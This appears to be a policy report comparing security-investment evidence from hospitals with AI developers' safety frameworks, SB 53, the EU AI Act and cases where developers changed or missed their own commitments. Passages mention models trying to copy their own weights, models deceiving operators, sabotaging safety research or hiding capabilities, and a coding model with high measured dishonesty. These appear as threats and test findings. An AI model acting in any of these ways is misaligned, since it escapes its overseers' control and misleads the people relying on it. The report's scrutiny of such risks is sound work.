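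### Hospital security spending and data breaches

Hospitals are the best-studied case in information security, because US law requires them to disclose breaches and an industry database records which security products they use. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) followed 2,386 health care organisations from 2005 to 2009 and distinguished proactive investment, made before any breach, from reactive investment, made after one. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) summarised the main finding, that proactive investment was associated with fewer security failures than reactive investment.

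They also asked whether proactive investment worked as well under a legal mandate. In a version of the analysis based on estimated costs, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4 per cent lower breach rate without a mandate, but only about 1 per cent lower with one. Reactive spending made no measurable difference. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the paper, suggests as an explanation that an organisation under a mandate may concentrate on meeting it instead of analysing its own threats.

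A mandate could still reduce breaches overall, even if it made each additional dollar of security spending less effective. In the same estimates, a hospital with no security spending of either kind had a 79 per cent lower breach rate if a mandate applied. If the mandate had already made hospitals fix the most obvious weaknesses, for example, the next dollar would prevent fewer breaches, however sincere the hospital was. The estimated difference between the effects of voluntary and mandated spending is also uncertain, because it is a little less than two standard errors from zero. Hospitals that invest early may be better managed in ways the data do not capture, although Kwon and Johnson included a correction for this.

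The same two researchers studied compliance more directly in 243 hospitals. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) found that compliance had no effect on actual security in hospitals with mature security operations. But *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, from Kroll, a company that sells security services, says that compliance with mandates did improve protection at the worst hospitals. This pattern is plausible because a minimum standard changes little at a hospital that already exceeds it.

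*When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examines why hospitals that buy the same security products get different results. It distinguishes "symbolic" adoption, in which an organisation takes up a practice mainly to look respectable, from "substantive" adoption, in which it builds the practice into its daily work. The study used data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It found that security products reduced breaches only at substantive adopters, and only after some time. Symbolic adopters tended to be older, smaller and run for profit.

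However, nobody directly observed which hospitals were symbolic adopters. A statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over the years, and the researchers then interpreted the groups using traits such as age and size. Because the breaches helped define the groups, the finding that security products worked in only one of them is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but the data suggested the opposite.

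Even the number of breached hospitals depends on how researchers count them. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in the chain, because most chains share an index of patients. For 2005 to 2010 they counted 515 breached hospitals, while Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases. Both methods are defensible, but estimates cannot be precise when the choice of method doubles the number of breached hospitals.

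Outside health care, *Where is IT in Information Security* followed 260 US-listed firms for eight years and concluded that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless the firm is also more alert to threats. This finding fits symbolic adoption. None of these studies compares firms that hold a certificate, such as ISO/IEC 27001, with similar firms that do not, so they do not show whether certification itself reduces breaches.

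### Why sincere volunteers do not make a voluntary scheme work

The hospital studies seem to favour voluntary investment, while the evidence from Responsible Care suggests that voluntary schemes fail. Both findings can be right, because the first concerns the effect on a firm that chooses to act and the second concerns the effect on a whole industry.

In a hypothetical industry of 100 companies, 20 are careful, and each of these has a 20 per cent chance of a breach in any year. The other 80 each have a 30 per cent chance. A new security standard would halve the risk at a careful company, which would use it to find and fix its weaknesses. Any other company would do the minimum that an inspector would accept, and its risk would fall only from 30 to 25 per cent. If the standard is voluntary, only the careful companies adopt it.

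| Invented example | Yearly risk at each of the 20 careful companies | Yearly risk at each of the 80 others | Expected breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 20% | 30% | 4 + 24 = 28 |
| Voluntary standard | 10% | 30% | 2 + 24 = 26 |
| Mandatory standard, with inspections | 10% | 25% | 2 + 20 = 22 |

The mandatory standard prevents six breaches a year and the voluntary one prevents two, because most of the breaches happen at companies that would never have volunteered. The mandatory standard looks less effective when measured per company, because it lowers the risk of a breach by an average of 6 percentage points, while the voluntary standard lowers it by 10 points at each company that adopts it.

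A researcher who compared the two groups under the voluntary standard would find a risk of 10 per cent among adopters and 30 per cent among non-adopters, and might credit the standard with the whole 20-point gap. But half of that gap is a selection effect, meaning that it existed beforehand because those who chose to adopt the standard already had lower risk.

Selection can also make a scheme look worse than it is. Suppose the careful companies see no need to join, and 40 of the others join to improve their image but change nothing. Members then have a 30 per cent risk and non-members about 27 per cent, so the scheme appears to increase risk even though it has no effect. This kind of selection may explain part of the Responsible Care result, although King and Lenox tried to avoid the problem by studying changes in emissions and adjusting for each firm's starting point.

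The conclusion depends on the invented numbers. If careful companies began working through a checklist instead of studying their own threats, their risk might fall only to 15 per cent. There would then be 23 breaches a year, still fewer than under the voluntary standard. But if nobody inspected the reluctant companies, or if they could hire a lenient auditor, their risk might stay at 30 per cent. The total would then be 27, more than under the voluntary standard. Gujarat's old audit system shows that a mandate can fail in roughly this way.

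### How far the results apply to AI developers

An experiment like Gujarat's is nearly impossible with so few leading AI developers. Duflo and colleagues had 473 factories and still considered the sample too small to test the four changes separately. Suppose a regulator applied new security rules to three of six developers, chosen at random, and all three went on to do better than all the others. Luck alone would produce that result one time in 20, and no clearer result is possible with six companies. Averages are also less useful in a small group. If one developer's security is far worse than the rest, a regulator mainly needs to know whether a rule would change that developer's behavior.

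The worst harms are also rare. King and Lenox measured routine emissions partly because chemical accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. Workplace injuries are common enough that researchers could detect a 9 per cent drop in a few hundred firms. If each of six AI developers had a 2 per cent chance a year of losing its model weights (another invented figure), the industry would expect about one theft every eight years. Researchers would need many decades of data to show that a rule had halved that risk, and the first theft might do most of the damage. They would have to measure something more frequent, such as the results of simulated attacks, and assume that it predicts theft.

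Polluters and developers can both adapt to audits, as when a factory manager runs the filters only on the day of the audit, but in security the attackers adapt too. A thief who finds one developer well protected can try another, so a safeguard could appear to have prevented a theft that it only moved elsewhere. The hospital evidence, if anything, suggests the opposite. Kwon and Johnson found larger benefits across a state than at a single organisation, which suggests that good security at one hospital helped its neighbours. But the hospital data include breaches caused by employees who bypassed security to save time. We can learn little from them about a national intelligence agency that has chosen one developer's weights as its target and can keep trying until a method works.

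The findings about auditors' incentives probably transfer better, because they concern the relationship between a company and its auditor, which is similar in many industries. But the Gujarat backchecks worked because a second engineer could take the same measurement at the same outlet. A second security assessor can likewise repeat a test of login controls, but has no instrument to measure how well a data centre would withstand an attack nobody has tried before.

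## What AI developers promise about security and what the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two documents about severe risks from their models, one to satisfy regulators and one that sets out the company's own policy. California's SB 53, the first US law on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Shortly before then, Anthropic said that its new Frontier Compliance Framework would meet the law's requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes further than the law. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division in May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to accompany its Preparedness Framework.

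The legal force of a promise depends on which document contains it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under that law. SB 53 therefore probably does not require OpenAI to keep promises that appear only in its Preparedness Framework. The law separately penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

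### Which attackers the developers promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a table that lists dangerous capabilities, the company's own plan for each, and what it recommends to the whole industry. The first capability is helping someone with an undergraduate science education make a chemical or biological weapon. For models that can do this, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it introduced in May 2025.

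The plan does not name the attackers these protections should stop, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) concentrates on those without the resources of a leading state, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. According to the change log on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), the company narrowed the standard in the same month. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. In this respect ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's SL3, which is meant to withstand attacks by a company's own staff.

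Anthropic thinks two later capabilities, replacing scarce world-class experts in weapons development and automating AI research, would probably require stronger security, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which is enough to stop the standard operations of leading state-backed groups. But SL4 appears only in the industry column, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. For the weapons capability, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of critical development work, but does not promise to stop a particular attacker.

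The company cites a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one pauses while the others continue. This argument partly applies to security, because a thief who cannot steal one company's weights may steal a rival's. It is weaker when one developer is clearly ahead, because that developer's weights are worth protecting whatever the others do. Anthropic accepts this point in an appendix, where it promises to delay development if necessary when it has a significant lead in highly capable models.

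OpenAI's compliance document lists insiders (employees and contractors) as a threat but does not specify which outside attackers the company's security should stop. It describes a security programme that protects model weights, training data and customer data, with safeguards such as encryption, staff screening, and limits on what running models can send out of their environment. The published text summarises a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains for European regulators, so the full version may specify the outside attackers.

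The other large Western developers had all published frameworks by late 2025. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists 2025 versions from Google DeepMind (September), Meta (July) and xAI (August). Google DeepMind promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta promises to limit access to a few experts and prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". xAI promises "appropriate" security, sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker. Its framework is the most direct of the three about which attacker it covers, but it leaves out states, the attackers that worry RAND most.

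These wordings date from 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026. It concludes that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

### The outside standards they cite

OpenAI bases its security programme on four ISO standards (27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701) and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits. ISO 27017 adds guidance for cloud services. ISO 27018 and 27701 mainly concern personal data rather than model weights, so they add little protection against the theft of a model. OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification among its checks, but it does not give the scope of the certificate or the audits in the framework, so a reader cannot tell whether they cover the clusters where it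 trains its models.

Anthropic refers to RAND's scale in the main text of its policy. Its October 2024 description of planned ASL-3 safeguards mentioned ISO 27001 and cited a framework for verifying where software came from, but Anthropic called that description non-binding.

The "industry best practice" that developers cite comes partly from developers themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, recommends security practices in its *Issue Brief*. It based them on information its members had published and discussions with their security experts. Much of the brief is sensible and quite specific. For example, it recommends requiring two or more administrators for critical tasks, and it names an encryption standard for stored weights. It also recommends ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. But the forum adds that its recommendations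 may not apply to all firms in all situations, so a developer that skips one can still claim to follow the brief.

### Where an outsider could check a promise

The table compares what an outside checker with access to the company would need to verify some of these promises. The quoted wording for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is from 2025.

| Promise | What a checker would need | What remains a matter of judgement |
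|---|---|---|
| OpenAI encrypts its weights in storage and in transit | The configuration of the systems that hold them | Very little |
| OpenAI has ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits | The certificate and the full reports | Whether their scope is wide enough |
| OpenAI implements "appropriate security mitigations" | An agreed meaning of "appropriate" | Nearly everything |
| Anthropic keeps measures at least as robust as its ASL-3 protections | Records of the original safeguards and the current ones | Whether a replacement is as strong as the original |
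| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | The publication dates | Nothing about timing, but a good deal about quality |
| Google DeepMind's security is "generally aligned" with a RAND level | Simulated attacks or an expert assessment | How close counts as aligned |
| Meta prevents theft as far as is "commercially practicable" | The company's costs and plans | How much it should be willing to spend |
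| xAI stops a motivated non-state attacker | A simulated attack by a team with similar resources | How skilled and well funded the attacker is |

The easiest promises to check mostly concern paperwork and timing. Anthropic says it "will" publish reports and keep records, but it "expects" to meet its goals for preventing theft and misuse and "cannot make guarantees" about them. It describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of planned improvements, as public goals rather than hard commitments. Its most concrete account of weight security is in the non-binding 2024 description, under which anyone seeking access to the weights would have needed a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.

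OpenAI mostly uses the present tense, which reads as a factual claim and is easier to disprove than a statement of hope. But it qualifies its claims: it calls the list of safeguards "non-exhaustive", gives approval by several people as an example of an access control, and says it "may" log the granting of access to model parameters.

Companies have a good reason for some of this vagueness. Attackers read the frameworks too, so it would be foolish to publish the location of every alarm. But disclosing a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights would help a thief very little, and a developer could give a regulator the sensitive details in confidence.

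*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found little in the frameworks that binds a company. It graded 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Low scores were likely, because those industries had decades to develop the practices behind the criteria. The scores cover risk management as a whole, not only security. They also measure what each company has committed to, so they could be a poor guide to how good its security is.

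### Who judges compliance and who may change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it explicitly.

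About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a report on weight security appeared on time without judging whether the security was adequate. Anthropic must get a fuller outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, though the trust can also ask for one. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the trust's approval and excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company.

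OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company's leadership approve or reject recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI promises a yearly assessment of its compliance document, but its legal department decides which updates the document needs. Outside experts "may" contribute, so their involvement is optional.

Both companies can rewrite their own promises. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic changed the policy five times between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current in December. OpenAI presents important changes in its compliance document to a board committee and the directors of its Irish subsidiary. It has 30 days after an update to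 publish the changes and its reasons, so it could relax a safeguard and tell the public a month later. In August, OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders.

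The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. This is a disclosure duty, so a developer that explains how ISO 27001 influenced its programme has provided this description, even if it adopted only part of the standard. SB 53 therefore does not incorporate ISO 27001 by reference in the way the CMMC rule incorporates NIST SP 800-171.

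A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a compliant one, makes a prohibited false statement or doesn't report a serious incident. The state attorney general enforces the law. Employees who work on risk can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and their employers may not retaliate. The largest developers also send the California Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

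Under SB 53, a developer must report unauthorised access to its model weights within 15 days, but only if the access leads to death or injury. Copying the weights without hurting anyone is not a reportable incident, although RAND's five security levels are meant to prevent such theft. By the time someone is hurt, the thief may have had the weights for years.

In a committee analysis, California State Assembly staff called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

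### Why a vaguer promise is safer in law

Suppose two developers each let any of 50 engineers copy model weights without anyone else's approval, and this happens 40 times in a year. The first developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy. The attorney general could use its access log to prove 40 breaches of that promise, and if a court counts each one separately, the penalty could reach $40 million. The second developer promises only "appropriate access controls". The attorney general would have to prove that letting one engineer act alone was inappropriate, and could end up in the contest between experts that the judge in the LabMD case imagined. The two developers have identical security, but the one that was more open about its intentions faces much greater legal risk.

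The first company can protect itself by tightening its security practices or by loosening its written commitments. Loosening the commitments is usually easier. The company has to publish the new wording and a reason for it, which may be embarrassing, but SB 53 does not require it to get anyone's permission.

A duty to publish and keep one's own promises does have value. A developer can't stay silent about weight security, because omitting a required topic from its framework is itself a violation. Nor can it quietly ignore a precise promise it has already made. Detailed promises earn higher public scores, and business customers may ask for them, so companies that want a reputation for safety will still make some. The law makes precise promises more credible but also riskier to make, so it could lead companies to make more of them or fewer.

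For a company with $500 million in revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share. In the earlier example of a $10 million safeguard, the fine had to exceed $5 million a year to change the company's decision. Under SB 53, that would take at least six maximum penalties every year, even if the state were certain to discover every violation.

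### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that offer such a model in the EU must meet the Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55 requires them to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

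"Adequate" is no clearer than "appropriate", and the *Code of Practice* (2025) exists partly to spell out what it means. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Each signatory must set a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its safeguards should stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. Insiders include models that try to copy their own weights out of the company's systems. The signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities, then put in place safeguards that meet the goal.

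The drafts of the Code were more specific. An early template for a framework under the Code, from the research non-profit METR, required security that met at least the goals of RAND's SL3. The template that METR (2025) based on the final Code does not mention this minimum. The change is limited because the final text describes attackers close to the ones SL3 is meant to stop, but without the reference to SL3, an inspector has no list of safeguards to use as a starting point. METR also notes that the security duty does not apply to a model weaker than one that anybody can already download, which is a sensible exception because attackers have no need to steal such a model.

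Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. That duty is stricter than a promise to follow industry custom, and it resembles Judge Hand's view in the tugboat case that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt available precautions.

A company may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but the Act still applies to it. According to official guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, such a company is expected to explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

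| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which attackers to stop? | The developer | The developer, but the list must include insiders and non-state outsiders |
| What if thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt? | No incident report | A report within 5 days |
| What if someone then dies? | A report within 15 days | A report on the death within 10 days |
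| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

After an EU incident, the signatory must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report that includes the root cause within 60 days of resolving it.

Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. A few months is too short to show how strictly the Commission will read words like "adequate". Its most important decisions will be about whether a company's Security Goal is demanding enough for its models. The public may learn little about those decisions, because signatories only have to publish a summary of their frameworks, and only where necessary.

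### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, with two main differences. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their frameworks must contain more detail. More detail could reduce the advantage of vague wording, depending on how strictly New York enforces the requirement. Kodama and Chen do not mention an audit duty.

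In mid-2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two laws. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* that the law also sets rules on access, record keeping and publication of the results. Developers must still write their own frameworks, cover cybersecurity in them, and update them every year.

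An audit makes it much more likely that someone will discover a broken promise. It also gives companies more reason to write vague promises, because an auditor who checks a company against its own promises can find a violation only where they are clear. The effect on security will depend on whether auditors may also report that a promise is too weak. It will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, since Gujarat required audits by qualified outsiders and still got false reports.

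California and Virginia are working on rules for AI auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a state register and bars unregistered auditors from conducting AI audits, while SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a commission to recommend a licensing system. A clear standard for auditors would help, but there would still be no standard for developers' security.

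State laws may set national practice. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, Illinois's audit requirement could influence companies well outside the state. KPMG sees the same possibility but warns that federal policy under a presidential executive order could override some state laws.

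### The case for letting developers write the rules, and the case against

Supporters of rules that developers write themselves base their case on how quickly AI changes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The outdated cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants is an example of rules falling behind.

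They also point out that most of the expertise is inside the companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Under the report's "trust but verify" approach, developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. California took this approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that the state had asked for advice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly presents disclosure as a source of information for later policy.

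A practical argument is that stricter bills tend to fail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it likewise said that the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. If so, SB 53 did not raise security much on the day it took effect, and its benefit is preventing a later decline. Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. This is true, but a developer can still weaken its framework openly, and the law does not require it to keep the more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy.

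*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the strongest criticism of the law, which is that it has no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The inspections of defence contractors and health organisations suggest that the lack of systematic checks is a serious weakness. Singer and colleagues want SB 53 to succeed, but they too think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate developers.

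The argument from expertise supports letting companies draft their own security plans, but not letting them decide whether those plans are strict enough, because they save money by accepting weaker ones. The argument from speed is persuasive for the upper security levels, where RAND's experts disagreed about which safeguards would work. It is weak for basic safeguards such as strong login checks, encrypted weights and approval by a second person, which the industry already recommends and which are unlikely to become obsolete soon. A legislature could require these safeguards directly and require a regulator to approve companies' plans for the harder problems. SB 53 does neither, and it gives no official the power to reject a framework for weak security.

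## How AI developers' conduct has compared with their commitments

AI companies made security promises to governments well before SB 53. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments covering safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments were not legally binding, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

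### Scoring 16 companies on their White House promises

Two years after the first signatures, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to assess whether companies had done what they promised. The commitments were too loosely worded to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers used the commitments' own text to divide them into 30 narrower questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored 1 on a question if the researchers found enough public evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. They assessed 16 companies, which produced 480 scores.

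The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

The companies did much worse on their third commitment, to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. Each company could earn one point for each of three measures: having cybersecurity practices for its weights, having a programme for detecting insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it. The average score was 17 per cent, or eight of the 48 points available to the 16 companies. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points, about half of the 15 available to them.

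These scores measure public disclosure. Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had deliberately published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, that it did a good deal but didn't disclose it, or that its documents had too little detail to earn credit. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have sound security reasons for not describing how it monitors its staff.

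Wang and colleagues could assess only what the companies had chosen to put online. A developer could therefore score three out of three by publishing a page describing all three safeguards and then neglecting them, while one that required two people to approve every copy of its weights and monitored its staff closely would score zero if it published nothing about either. The US health department's desk audits had a similar weakness because they also relied on documents, but the department could at least demand them from the organisations it audited.

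Some zeros also reflect the wording of the commitments more than the companies' conduct. The White House asked every signatory to protect its model weights, although some mostly do not develop models. The July 2023 text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so, read literally, it did not apply to new models from a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals. The September version closed that gap for the companies that signed then, because it compared each company's models with its own previous best.

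The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour either. A company that already paid outsiders to report flaws in its products could earn points for continuing to do so. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories to future commitments publish a report after six months, partly to make clear what they did because of the commitments. They also want commitments to specify what evidence would show that they had been kept.

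The low score for weight security is therefore strong evidence that the public could not tell how well the companies protected their weights, but only weak evidence that they protected them badly. SB 53 has since required the largest developers to publish some information about weight security, so a repeat of the exercise should find more disclosure.

### Which broken promises come to light

Such a scorecard will also miss a company that documents a promise and then breaks it. Evidence of broken promises comes from individual cases, and the known cases are unrepresentative. Outsiders usually learn of a broken promise because a company published something that conflicts with an earlier, precise statement, or because someone outside the company was harmed and complained.

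For example, suppose two developers each break ten of their own rules in a year. Critics spot five breaches by the developer that publishes detailed test results, but only one by the developer that publishes little. The first looks five times worse, although the two behaved equally badly. OpenAI is involved in two of the four cases described here and also had the highest score for disclosure. Both facts may partly reflect how much it publishes, how many models it releases and how closely people watch it.

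A case can still show that a kind of failure happens, how the company explained it, and whether anyone had the power to reject the explanation. It cannot show how often that kind of failure happens, and four cases cannot be used to rank the companies.

### Anthropic changes its standard before applying it

On 14 May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to apply its ASL-3 protections for the first time, it put into effect version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This version widened the ASL-3 standard's exception from state-compromised insiders to all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defined as people who had, or could request, continuing access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place.

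Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publicly objected that a company should not lower a requirement just before it has to meet it. He also disputed Anthropic's view, as he described it, that the change was minor. He said the company had not disclosed how many employees could get access to systems that process the weights, and he thought it might be a large share of the technical staff.

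How many employees the standard covers depends on how its exception is defined. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom work on systems that handle the weights. If the exception applies only to those 50, the standard still covers thefts by the other 950. If it applies to anyone who can request access, and 600 engineers can, it takes in most of the company. Under either definition, the standard doesn't cover thefts by the people best placed to steal a model.

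In Anthropic's favour, some of the more than 100 security controls it announced do restrain insiders. They include approval by a second person for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems, both of which would hinder an employee acting alone. The company may therefore have been doing more about insiders than its standard required, and may have narrowed the wording because it was not ready to promise that the measures would stop a determined insider. That would be more honest than claiming a protection it did not have.

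It would also mean that Anthropic's security did not meet the earlier wording, or that the company was not sure it did. Nobody outside the company can settle this without examining the safeguards as they stood in May 2025. Anthropic did not break its policy as amended. The policy allowed amendments, and the company recorded this one in its public change log. Anyone who checked the protections against the policy in force on 22 May would have been using the weaker version. Auditors of a self-written standard therefore need the earlier versions and their dates as well as the current text.

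### xAI misses a number it had just set

xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 was vague about security but unusually exact about honesty. The company would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure makes statements that conflict with the answers it gives under neutral conditions.

Later the same month, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI's model card, which describes the model and its test results, reported a dishonesty rate of roughly 70 per cent. Anyone comparing the two documents could see that this rate exceeded the limit.

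xAI explained in the model card that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so it did not consider the result a serious concern. There is something to this. MASK was not designed for programming tools, and a model that seldom discusses politics or business has fewer occasions to mislead anybody about them. But a programmer also needs a truthful answer to the question of whether the code passed its tests. And a company that wants a looser limit for programming tools can write one into its framework before the release.

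This promise was about honesty rather than security, but it is the clearest test among the four cases because xAI both set the limit and supplied the measurement. The precise wording made the miss easy to detect, but it did not stop the release, because xAI alone judged whether its reason for an exception was good enough. SB 53 did not apply until the following January. A large developer that did the same today with a limit in its statutory framework would have to explain itself to the attorney general.

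### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of OpenAI's framework

The first public dispute of that kind came within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can work through long programming tasks on its own. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, a label no earlier model had received. A High model can remove current limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

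The framework sets out extra safeguards for this level. Some are meant to stop customers from misusing the model, and OpenAI described those at length. Others are meant to protect against the model itself deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this second kind. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute that followed in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

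The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring safeguards against a misbehaving model whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The two readings lead to different results only for a model that is strong at hacking but not very autonomous, and OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as such a model.

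OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. That complaint is reasonable, because a developer that explains its rule in the same document that announces the model has in effect chosen the rule after seeing the model, even if the explanation is sincere.

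Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone has to decide whether the model is autonomous. The company said that indirect tests showed no long-range autonomy and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, and the system card contains evidence both for and against it.

| Evidence on the model's autonomy | Which side it helps |
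|---|---|
| In tests by Irregular, a security firm, it solved none of the challenges in a set that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks | OpenAI |
| It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex | Midas Project |
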